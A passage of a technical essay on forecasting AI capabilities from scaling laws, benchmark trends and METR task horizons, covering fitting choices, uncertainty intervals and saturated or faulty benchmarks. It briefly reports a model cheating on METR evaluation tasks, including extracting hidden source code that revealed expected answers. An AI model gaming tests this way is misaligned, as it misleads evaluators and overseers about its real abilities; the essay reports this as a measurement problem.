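The size of this effect follows from the slope of the sigmoid. The derivative of σ(x) is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so the chain rule gives

dQ/dℓ = −k × Q(1 − Q)

This slope multiplies any small error in the predicted loss. The table applies the formula with k = 10 and a loss error of 0.02, which is 1% of a loss of 2.0.

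| True score | Error in percentage points | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 15% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 10% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2% |

An error in loss changes the predicted benchmark score by the most points in the middle of the curve, but the relative error in the score is largest for low scores. For a model like Chinchilla, a 1% error in loss is about 0.02, and lowering the loss by that much would take about 75% more compute under Hoffmann's formula.

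This approximation is inaccurate for large errors, so the forecaster has to use the sigmoid itself. With k = 10 and a true score of 50%, the standard formula's average error of 0.149 on Delphi would produce a forecast of either 82% or 18%. The error of 0.50 from leaving E out on Pythia would turn a true score of 10% into a forecast of 94%.

The sigmoid also turns equal errors in loss into unequal errors in score. If the true score is 10%, a predicted loss that is 0.1 too low gives a forecast of 23%, and one that is 0.1 too high gives 4%. Loss forecasts that are right on average will therefore give score forecasts that are too high on average at the bottom of the curve and too low at the top.

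The curve's steepness depends on the unit of loss. At 4.5 bytes to a token, a steepness of 10 per nat is about 31 per bit per byte, so an error of 0.02 bits per byte can shift the score by nearly 16 points, compared with 5 points for an error of 0.02 nats per token. Steepness also depends on the benchmark. Guessing on a four-option test scores 25% rather than zero, which reduces the largest possible slope by a quarter. Averaging many tasks with different midpoints flattens the curve further.

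### Ladders with a fixed ratio of text to parameters

Some developers give every model in the ladder the same number of tokens per parameter. This is a reasonable way to train models but a poor way to fit the law, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show. If D = rN in every run, the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(rN)^β

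When the exponents α and β are equal, the last two terms shrink at the same rate and merge:

L = E + (A + B/r^α)/N^α

The data then determine only the sum in the bracket, not A and B separately. If r is 20 and both exponents are 0.3, setting both A and B to 400 gives the same losses as setting A to 200 and B to 891, at every model size. But for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss is E + 0.48 with the equal constants and E + 0.38 with the unequal ones. With k = 10, that gap of 0.10 is the difference between scores of 50% and 73%.

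In practice, the exponents usually differ a little, so the runs contain some information about the split between A and B. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the condition number, which measures how much noise can distort the estimates, grows with the inverse square of the difference between the exponents. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the condition number.

Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. Ladders whose runs did not follow fixed ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons, even against a ladder with twelve different ratios. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the advantage for large runs is uncertain. They also screened 24 published designs, and 13 fell short of their threshold, including the OLMo ladder with its four ratios from 20 to 200. Most of the 13 missed it by less than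 a factor of four, which they take as a sign that the split is poorly determined, not that the fit is useless.

The problem matters little if the planned run has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as the ladder, because the merged formula is enough in that case. A developer that might choose another ratio should vary it in the small runs. Delphi does this, with about one token per parameter in one of its smaller models and 25 in its largest.

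### Putting an interval on the forecast

A forecast score of 65% has limited use for a developer that doesn't know whether 50% is also plausible. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that the scaling law has the right shape and that the errors around it follow a normal distribution. Both assumptions are unsafe far beyond the data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, simulated data resembling Pythia's and found that intervals meant to contain 95% of the results contained only 61% at larger scales.

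They propose split conformal prediction. The forecaster fits the law to some of the runs, predicts the losses of the others and records the size of each error on a logarithmic scale. The half-width of a 90% interval is the error size that about 90% of the set-aside runs don't exceed. If that error is 1%, a predicted loss of 2.00 gets an interval from 1.98 to 2.02. With k = 10 and a central forecast of 50%, the score interval then runs from 45% to 55%. In the simulation, intervals intended to have 90% coverage had 89.7%.

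Conformal methods normally assume that the new run is statistically like the runs set aside. A run with hundreds of times more compute may not be, so success in a simulation doesn't guarantee the same coverage for a real frontier model. To build a 90% interval from n runs set aside, the method ranks their errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, so it needs at least nine runs. Many ladders have few runs to spare near the top, where setting runs aside would be most informative.

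A more realistic check imitates the forecast inside the ladder. The developer fits the law to the smaller runs, such as those below 10^20 FLOP, predicts the larger ones and looks at how the errors grow with distance from the fitted runs. They can grow abruptly. *Meta Models* combines a Hoffmann formula with a machine-learning model that predicts the formula's errors. On Delphi, the combination's error was 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. An interval based on the errors at 10^22 would have been far too narrow for the largest run.

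The developer can estimate an interval for the predicted score by resampling the ladder many times, refitting both curves each time and recording the score they predict. Refitting both curves to the same resample preserves any correlation between their errors. Resampling does not test whether the curves have the right shape, so the final interval should also reflect the errors from forecasts inside the ladder. Short benchmarks add sampling noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so even if the forecast were perfect, the measured score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points.

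### When loss does not determine the score

Some benchmark scores don't follow loss in any simple way. Lourie and colleagues (2025) analysed existing data on how scores change with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the pattern completely. The chain's success on a few benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a new one, especially if researchers chose those benchmarks because their scores rise smoothly.

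General loss is an imperfect predictor of benchmark scores partly because it is an average over all tokens. If 1% of the tokens in the test text are the results of calculations, cutting the loss on them by 1.0 lowers the average by only 0.01. The model may have become much better at arithmetic, but the change in average loss is smaller than the typical error of a loss forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu et al., 2026) instead uses the losses on individual tokens, and replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the progress of earlier models during training. Unlike a single sigmoid, such a network can represent scores that level off or fall. But it learns from past models, so its accuracy on a much larger run still needs testing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also looks for better predictors of scores than average loss.

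After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and often reward it for solving problems correctly. This post-training can raise its benchmark scores without making it better at predicting ordinary text, or even a benchmark's reference solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured bits per byte in families of post-trained models and found the trend with model size too irregular for a two-step forecast. In three of the four families, the fitted floor was zero, which would mean a large enough model could predict the solutions perfectly.

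Models of the same size can score very differently on AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5 32B solved 13% of the problems and Qwen3 32B solved 75%. Differences in pretraining probably explain part of the gap, but Qwen3 also had post-training for long reasoning. A chain built only from pretrained models, like Delphi, would miss any gain from post-training and forecast too low a score for the finished model.

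A developer can reduce this error by giving every model in the ladder the same post-training and fitting the sigmoid to the resulting scores. This works only if the small models' response to post-training predicts the large model's response. Outside forecasters rarely know what post-training a future model will receive, but the trend in released models' scores already includes past gains from post-training.

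## Extending the trend in scores or task horizons

Direct extrapolation uses only past results and their dates. The forecaster picks a series of results, keeps only those from models that set a record when they came out, and plots them on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line. The forecaster then chooses how many years to include, fits the line and extends it. Fitting takes minutes, but the choices before it can move the forecast date for reaching a one-month task horizon by more than a year.

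### Choosing the series

The results should come from the same tasks, scored in the same way, over several years. Consistent scoring can be hard to maintain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so a forecaster who adds this model to the series has to check that METR treated cheating by earlier models the same way.

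Forecasts of the frontier usually fit the trend line only to models that beat all earlier ones, because a small, cheap model released later would pull the line down. But a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement is too high. If the errors are about the same size every year, this raises the whole line without changing its slope. If they grow, the line also becomes too steep. The list of records can also be incomplete. METR warns against treating its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point listed GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon.

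### From task results to a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. When it has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates the length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this measure by reporting that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

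Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits an S-curve to the results. A March post on modelling choices by METR (2026) gives the details. The fit finds the horizon h and steepness β that maximise

Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

Here S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task, p is the success rate the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight, one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families. A family of 20 similar tasks counts as much as 4.5 unrelated ones, so it cannot dominate the fit. To get an interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time.

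The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success on METR's older tasks but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.6.

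The shape of the curve affects both the 50% and 80% horizons. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next model, by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Despite the better results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. A version in which all models share one β best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

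### Choosing the scale

A logarithmic scale suits task horizons because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on it. For percentage scores, the usual choice is the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the score written as a fraction. The logit has no upper or lower limit.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, but they show how the choice of scale affects an extrapolation. A straight line through the percentages and one through their logits both reach 80% in about August 2027. The first then reaches 95% in January 2028 and soon passes 100%, which is impossible. The second reaches 95% in mid-2028 and, converted back to percentages, levels off below 100%.

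METR's model links the two scales. If the horizon grows exponentially and β stays constant, the logit of the score on tasks of any fixed length rises linearly with time. With β at 0.6, one doubling of the horizon raises a 50% score to about 60%, and the next raises it to 70%.

### Choosing the window

In January, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and published doubling times for three windows. The table gives these doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

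| Models released since | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the 196.5 days combine their old horizons with new ones for later models.

Progress since 2024 looks more than twice as fast as the long-run trend, but some of this comes from the switch to a larger task suite. The switch lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend.

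A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but its slope is much less certain. For a straight line with scatter s around it, the standard error of the slope is

s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. Halving the window halves the number of models and quarters their average squared distance from t̄. The sum falls to an eighth, and the standard error nearly triples.

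The choice of window also depends on an assumption about whether faster progress will last. A forecaster who starts in 2024 assumes that whatever sped up progress around then will continue, while one who starts in 2019 treats the faster pace as noise or as a one-off gain that will run out. The fit cannot show which assumption is right. In April, the journalist Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the latest apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

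Results after the original paper favour the faster pace. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January essay for METR (2026) on the method's limits that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. Doubling every seven months would have produced 2.4-fold growth over the same period, and doubling every four months would have produced 4.8-fold growth.

Later reports are less precise. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found continued exponential growth on tasks with checkable results, though according to its title, capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal relayed a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between METR's two faster January figures.

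### One working month, starting from Claude Opus 4.6

METR measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The number of doublings from there to a working month of 167 hours is

log₂(167 / 11.98) ≈ 3.8

At 88.6 days per doubling, this takes 337 days and gives January 2027. At 130.8 days the date is June 2027, and at 196.5 days it is February 2028. The pace Faisal relayed gives March 2027.

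The slowest of these forecasts, February 2028, starts from Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours and applies the older doubling time of 207 days. Kwa and colleagues' original trend, which had that doubling time, reached 167 hours in mid-2029. It implies a horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 measured 12. The 2028 forecast therefore assumes that horizons jumped well above the original trend, kept the gain and then returned to the old pace. Someone who thinks the original trend was right all along, and that Opus 4.6's measurement was too high by chance, would extrapolate from that trend and still forecast 2029.

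The starting value is uncertain. According to Lee, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 130.8 days per doubling, those limits give dates from July 2026 to November 2027. Uncertainty in the doubling time matters less. Its interval of 107 to 161 days gives dates from March to October 2027 if the starting value is exact. Taking the starting value from a line fitted to all the record models reduces the error, because some of the models' errors cancel. But it can't remove errors they share, such as a wrong length for a task they all attempted.

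A short forecast can also test the rates. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, and Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after it. Extrapolating from 320 minutes at the three rates, fastest first, gives 566, 471 and 414 minutes for February 2026, but METR measured 719 minutes for Opus 4.6.

These figures are not directly comparable because METR corrected its method in March, after the 320-minute estimate but before the 719-minute one. The earlier fit included a penalty on β² that made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Correcting the 320-minute starting value would probably lower all three forecasts and increase their error.

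Even so, one model is weak evidence against any of the rates, because all three predictions fall inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, between the two slower forecasts.

### The case for extending the trend

Extrapolating a trend requires fewer assumptions than using a compute-chain model. The trend has only a starting level and a growth rate, and anyone can estimate both from public results.

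The trend also includes the effects of drivers that nobody has measured or identified. If developers find better training data, improve the software around a model or let it reason for longer, the gains appear in the horizon. In March 2025, a forecaster with no theory of what drove these gains could have assumed a doubling every four months and underestimated the horizon nine months later by only about a fifth. Forecasters who expect progress to accelerate also use the series. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

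### What a steady trend can hide

If a steady trend only reflects steady growth in inputs such as compute and spending, it gives no guidance once that growth changes.

A dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it is to identify what drives a trend, even with access to a company's internal data. METR examined the company's data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

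In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam cites a different analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the pace could keep rising as AI systems do more of the research, but if spending is the main cause, the pace should fall when spending growth does. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is correct because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

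Naam's main objection is that benchmark trends overstate what AI systems can do at work. Using company data, he estimates that models have an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for flawed tasks and tools. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A constant gap would only delay the forecast, by about five doublings for a factor of 33, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. METR had expected a gap because its tasks are self-contained, while real jobs often require context that a newcomer lacks.

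### 50% or 80% success

A model that fails half the time may be useless for some jobs, so a forecaster may prefer the 80% horizon. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon but lags it by 2/β doublings. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. This gap is a delay of seven months at the fastest of METR's January rates and 16 months at the slowest.

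When the time horizons at 50% and 80% success are fitted separately, the delay from requiring the higher success rate can depend on which trend is extrapolated. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a member of METR's staff found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delayed the forecast one-month horizon by a few months on the recent trend and by around a year on the long-run trend.

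The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates. In OpenAI's figures, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Fitting METR's curve to these results and those for two-to-four-hour tasks, with each group placed at the geometric mean of its range, gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough because both 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the data, but the 16-minute figure is close to Naam's estimate. The calculation suggests that a doubling time measured at 50% success may be far too optimistic for reliable work.

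### Exponential or faster

An exponential has a constant doubling time. In a hyperbolic curve, h = A/(t* − t), each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon h becomes infinite at the date t*. Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, hyperbolic and linear fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Without data from the slower part of the curve, small changes in the results would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

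In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project expected task horizons to grow faster than exponentially. That August, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's horizons on the forum LessWrong, in *tdko's Shortform*. Another commenter called the model's 25-minute horizon at 80% success strong evidence against the scenario, whose line reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about that date, since Opus 4.5, released in November, had a horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older tasks. But a chart that Naam reproduces shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only months behind the scenario's line.

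By November 2026 the scenario was further off. It had models doing tasks that take people months, while Benjamin Todd estimated, in a figure Naam also cites, that the best available models could do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. It had also acknowledged from the start that horizons on benchmarks might be much longer than horizons on real work, so Naam's company data are evidence more against a literal reading of its chart than against its stated view.

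The choice of curve matters little for the one-month forecast. Suppose the first doubling after Opus 4.6 takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

130.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days

The 3.8 doublings then take 432 days, so the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, in April 2027 instead of June. At the constant rate, the horizon on that April date would be about 118 hours. That difference is smaller than the factor-of-two error METR often finds for a single model, so measured horizons could reach a working month without showing which curve is right.

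Further ahead, the two forecasts diverge widely. In September 2029, the accelerating curve becomes infinite, while the constant rate gives a horizon of about 12,000 hours, or six working years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending either kind of trend much past a horizon of one working month. By then AI systems may be speeding up AI research, and limits on the growth of compute could slow progress around 2030.

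## Scores stuck near zero or near the maximum

A benchmark can't show early progress until models can answer a few of its questions, or further progress once the best models answer nearly all of them. Both problems affect compute chains as well as trend lines. They also affect task horizons, which have no maximum but are measured on a limited set of tasks.

### What a score near either end reveals

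Suppose a benchmark has n questions and a model's true score is Q. Chance gives the measured score a standard error of √(Q(1 − Q)/n), which is smallest near 0 and 100%, so extreme scores look precise. But a forecaster usually extends the trend in logits, and near the ends a small change in score is a large change in logits. On that scale the standard error is

1 / √(n × Q × (1 − Q))

With 100 questions, the standard error of a score in logits is 0.20 at a score of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99% or 1%. A rise from 60% to 80% is also about 1.0 logits. If the best models gain that much in a year, the standard error of a single score of 99% is equivalent to about a year of progress.

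The logit of a zero score is undefined. A model that fails 43 out of 43 problems could have a true success rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence, so a series of zeros is compatible with either no progress or a lot of progress.

Forecasts can look better than they are when scores are near the maximum. If every new model scores between 90% and 100%, someone who always predicts 95% will never miss by more than five points, but no one can tell from that forecast which model is better or when the next advance will come.

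### Why early scores do not fix the ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling may be below 100%, for example because some of its answer keys are wrong. The S-curve then needs a third constant, the ceiling A:

score = A × σ(a + b × year)

Suppose the best score was 60% last year and is 80% this year. With a ceiling of 100%, the logit rises from 0.41 to 1.39, and another step of the same size gives 91% next year. With a ceiling of 90%, the forecaster first divides the scores by 0.9. The logit then rises from 0.69 to 2.08, and the forecast for next year is 87%. Both curves pass through the two known scores.

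The forecasts differ by only four points, but the choice of ceiling has a larger effect on when the best score reaches a given level. It reaches 89% after 0.7 more years with the higher ceiling and 1.7 with the lower one. It reaches 95% after 1.6 years with the higher ceiling and never with the lower one.

Lower scores contain even less information about the ceiling. When x is very negative, σ(x) is almost equal to eˣ, so the formula becomes

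score ≈ e^(a + ln A + b × year)

When scores are near zero, the data determine only the sum a + ln A, where a is the intercept and A is the ceiling, so a lower ceiling with a larger intercept fits about as well. If the first two yearly scores are 1% and 2%, a ceiling of 100% gives 3.96% for the third year and a ceiling of 50% gives 3.92%. Distinguishing these two predictions would take a benchmark with about a million questions.

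### Full benchmarks and faulty questions

The best score on a benchmark can rise from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared it saturated. A score of 97.6% means that the model missed one of the 41 private problems.

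Some of that rise came from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the update raised scores across models and left their rankings mostly unchanged. A forecaster who puts old and new scores in one trend would therefore mistake part of the corrections' effect for progress.

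Early quality checks did not reveal FrontierMath's true ceiling. Epoch AI first re-reviewed a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20, which suggests a ceiling of about 95%. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final error rate was 42%, which implies a ceiling near 58% if a correct solution to a faulty problem never earns a point.

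SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had a similar problem. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests require a function name that the task description omits, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

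That makes 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If models could solve none of these, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would change how much progress appears to have slowed. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.35 logits with a ceiling of 100%, but 1.25 logits with a ceiling of 83.6%, more than three times as much.

But models can score above this ceiling, possibly because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the task description omitted. Claude Mythos later scored 93.9%, well above the 83.6% ceiling. Leaked answers raise the scores that faulty questions lower, so a forecaster can't estimate the ceiling just by counting faults.

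OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. A later audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### The top of METR's task suite

If a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than any task in the data, so estimating it requires extrapolating the fitted curve.

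METR's January 2026 suite has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. METR therefore gave Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their lengths, which makes the best models' horizons too long. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Another method, which adds noise to the lengths and extrapolates back to zero noise, suggested a reduction of about 30%, but METR could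 not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

There are so few long tasks that scoring a few attempts differently can change the result completely. METR (2026) tried three ways of treating the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The last column shows when the model time horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, if it doubled every 130.8 days from June 2026, the month of the test.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | One-month horizon |
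|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | already passed |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, which counts against the highest figure. But if a forecaster needs the trend to decide which measurement to believe, that measurement is poor evidence about whether the trend has changed.

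### The same problem in a compute chain

Predicting loss first has the same problems, because the last link of a compute chain is fitted to the same benchmark scores. Suppose two models with losses of 2.00 and 1.95 score 60% and 80%. Even with a perfect forecast that the next model's loss will be 1.90, the curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 91% and the curve with a ceiling of 90% gives 87%, as they did when fitted to years.

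Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the two-step forecast of GSM8K accuracy on Marin's Delphi ladder, fitting both steps to the smaller models only. Those models got almost no answers right, so the step from bits per byte to accuracy was fitted to scores near zero. The forecast for the largest model was also almost zero, which was 16 to 24 percentage points too low. Bits per byte had improved steadily, but the data didn't show how much that improvement would raise accuracy.

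Adding eleven stronger outside models, as Marin had done, made the second step fit well. But the forecasts were still poor when the researchers held out most of the ladder, because of small errors in the predicted bits per byte.

### Correcting scores and ceilings

The cheapest remedy is to rescale the scores. If random guessing earns a score g and the highest attainable score is m, the corrected score is

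(score − g) / (m − g)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 40% on a four-option test to 20%. Epoch AI corrects for both guessing and faulty problems before it combines benchmarks into its capability index. For the old version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4. This raises a score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 to 70%. The early estimate of one faulty problem in 20 would have raised it to only 42%, so the correction depends on how accurately the audit estimates the error rate.

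Without an audit, the forecaster can fit the ceiling only after several successive frontier models have levelled off below 100%. Before that, it is more honest to repeat the forecast with a few plausible ceilings and report the range. METR tried a fixed limit in its horizon model by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, since people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. This version predicted about as well as the standard one on task families left out of the fit, and the data did not show whether the model should include the limit.

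Repeated runs can also help estimate the highest score a benchmark allows. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that the share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling all runs of all the models Epoch AI had tested raised the share to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that it would stay below 70% with further runs. A later audit found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, leaving 57% sound. The match may be a coincidence, but some of what looked like a limit on the models probably came from the test.

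### Moving to harder tasks

When the best scores on a benchmark are near the maximum, correcting it no longer helps much, and researchers have to write harder tasks. Scores on the new tasks often start near zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them in a form that software can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra, which had scored near the maximum on Tier 4, solved two problems (3%). Solving one more would raise the logit of its score by 0.4, and solving one fewer would lower it by 0.7, so the first few years of scores on such a benchmark will give only a rough trend.

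METR's test of whether models can design useful evaluations also produced a score of zero, Newsroom America reported, which gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. To predict when models will succeed at such work, forecasters need a measure that distinguishes attempts that nearly succeed from those that come nowhere close.

### Giving weak models hints

One way to get such a measure is to make the task easier by a known amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues give models part of the solution to each problem and control how much with a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark. They use three kinds of hint:

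- **Truncation** shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, with H as the fraction shown.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution but hides a random fraction 1 − H of its words.
- **Logit mixing** uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each step, both models give every possible next token a numerical score, and the procedure adds H times the teacher's score to the weaker model's before choosing a token.

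The worked solutions leave out the final answer so that a model can't copy it. When shown half the words of the solution, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scores above 7% on GSM8K. Accuracy rises smoothly as more of the solution is shown, and larger models generally score higher than smaller ones.

The researchers then fit one formula to all the models and all the hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

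C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or, for released models, of the number of parameters. A is the ceiling, L is the lower end of the S-curve and F is a floor that the prediction cannot go below. In the formula, a hint can substitute for scale. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 6, for example, a hint level of 0.5 would add as much to the sum inside the S-curve as multiplying compute by 100. A small model with that hint would then show roughly how a model with 100 times its compute performs without one.

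Without hints, the small models all score near zero, so many values of the slope β₁ fit equally well. The hints spread the models out over the part of the curve where differences in their scores can be measured, and those differences determine β₁. To forecast a larger model's score on the original benchmark, the researchers enter its C and set H to zero.

They compared this with an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields). The median error was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without. In one test with only two small Qwen2.5 models to fit, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for the largest model in the family, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3.0 points. In the paper's main tests, an average of the truncation and masking forecasts beat the ordinary curve in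 17 of 19 cases. Those tests use families in which some models score zero and others don't, where hints should help most.

Logit mixing on Delphi gave the most accurate result. The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was given the full solution. A law fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. The ordinary curve's prediction was 13 points too low when fitted to the same models and 12 points too low when fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

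These forecasts need more care than the headline errors suggest. On Delphi, masking alone gave long-range forecasts well below the true score, and truncation gave forecasts well above it. Their average did well because the errors offset each other, which may not happen on another benchmark. Logit mixing also needed several copies of each small model, trained from different random starting points. With one copy, its average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was the only real ladder among the five families, since the models within each of the others differ in more than size.

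Making a test easier is not enough by itself. As a control, the researchers gave the model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise let it try alone. Its accuracy is then

H + (1 − H) × (accuracy without help)

Every model with an unhinted score of zero gets the same hinted score, so the easier test doesn't show which of them is closer to solving the problem, and the forecasts were very poor. A useful hint leaves some work for the model to do, so that better models can score higher.

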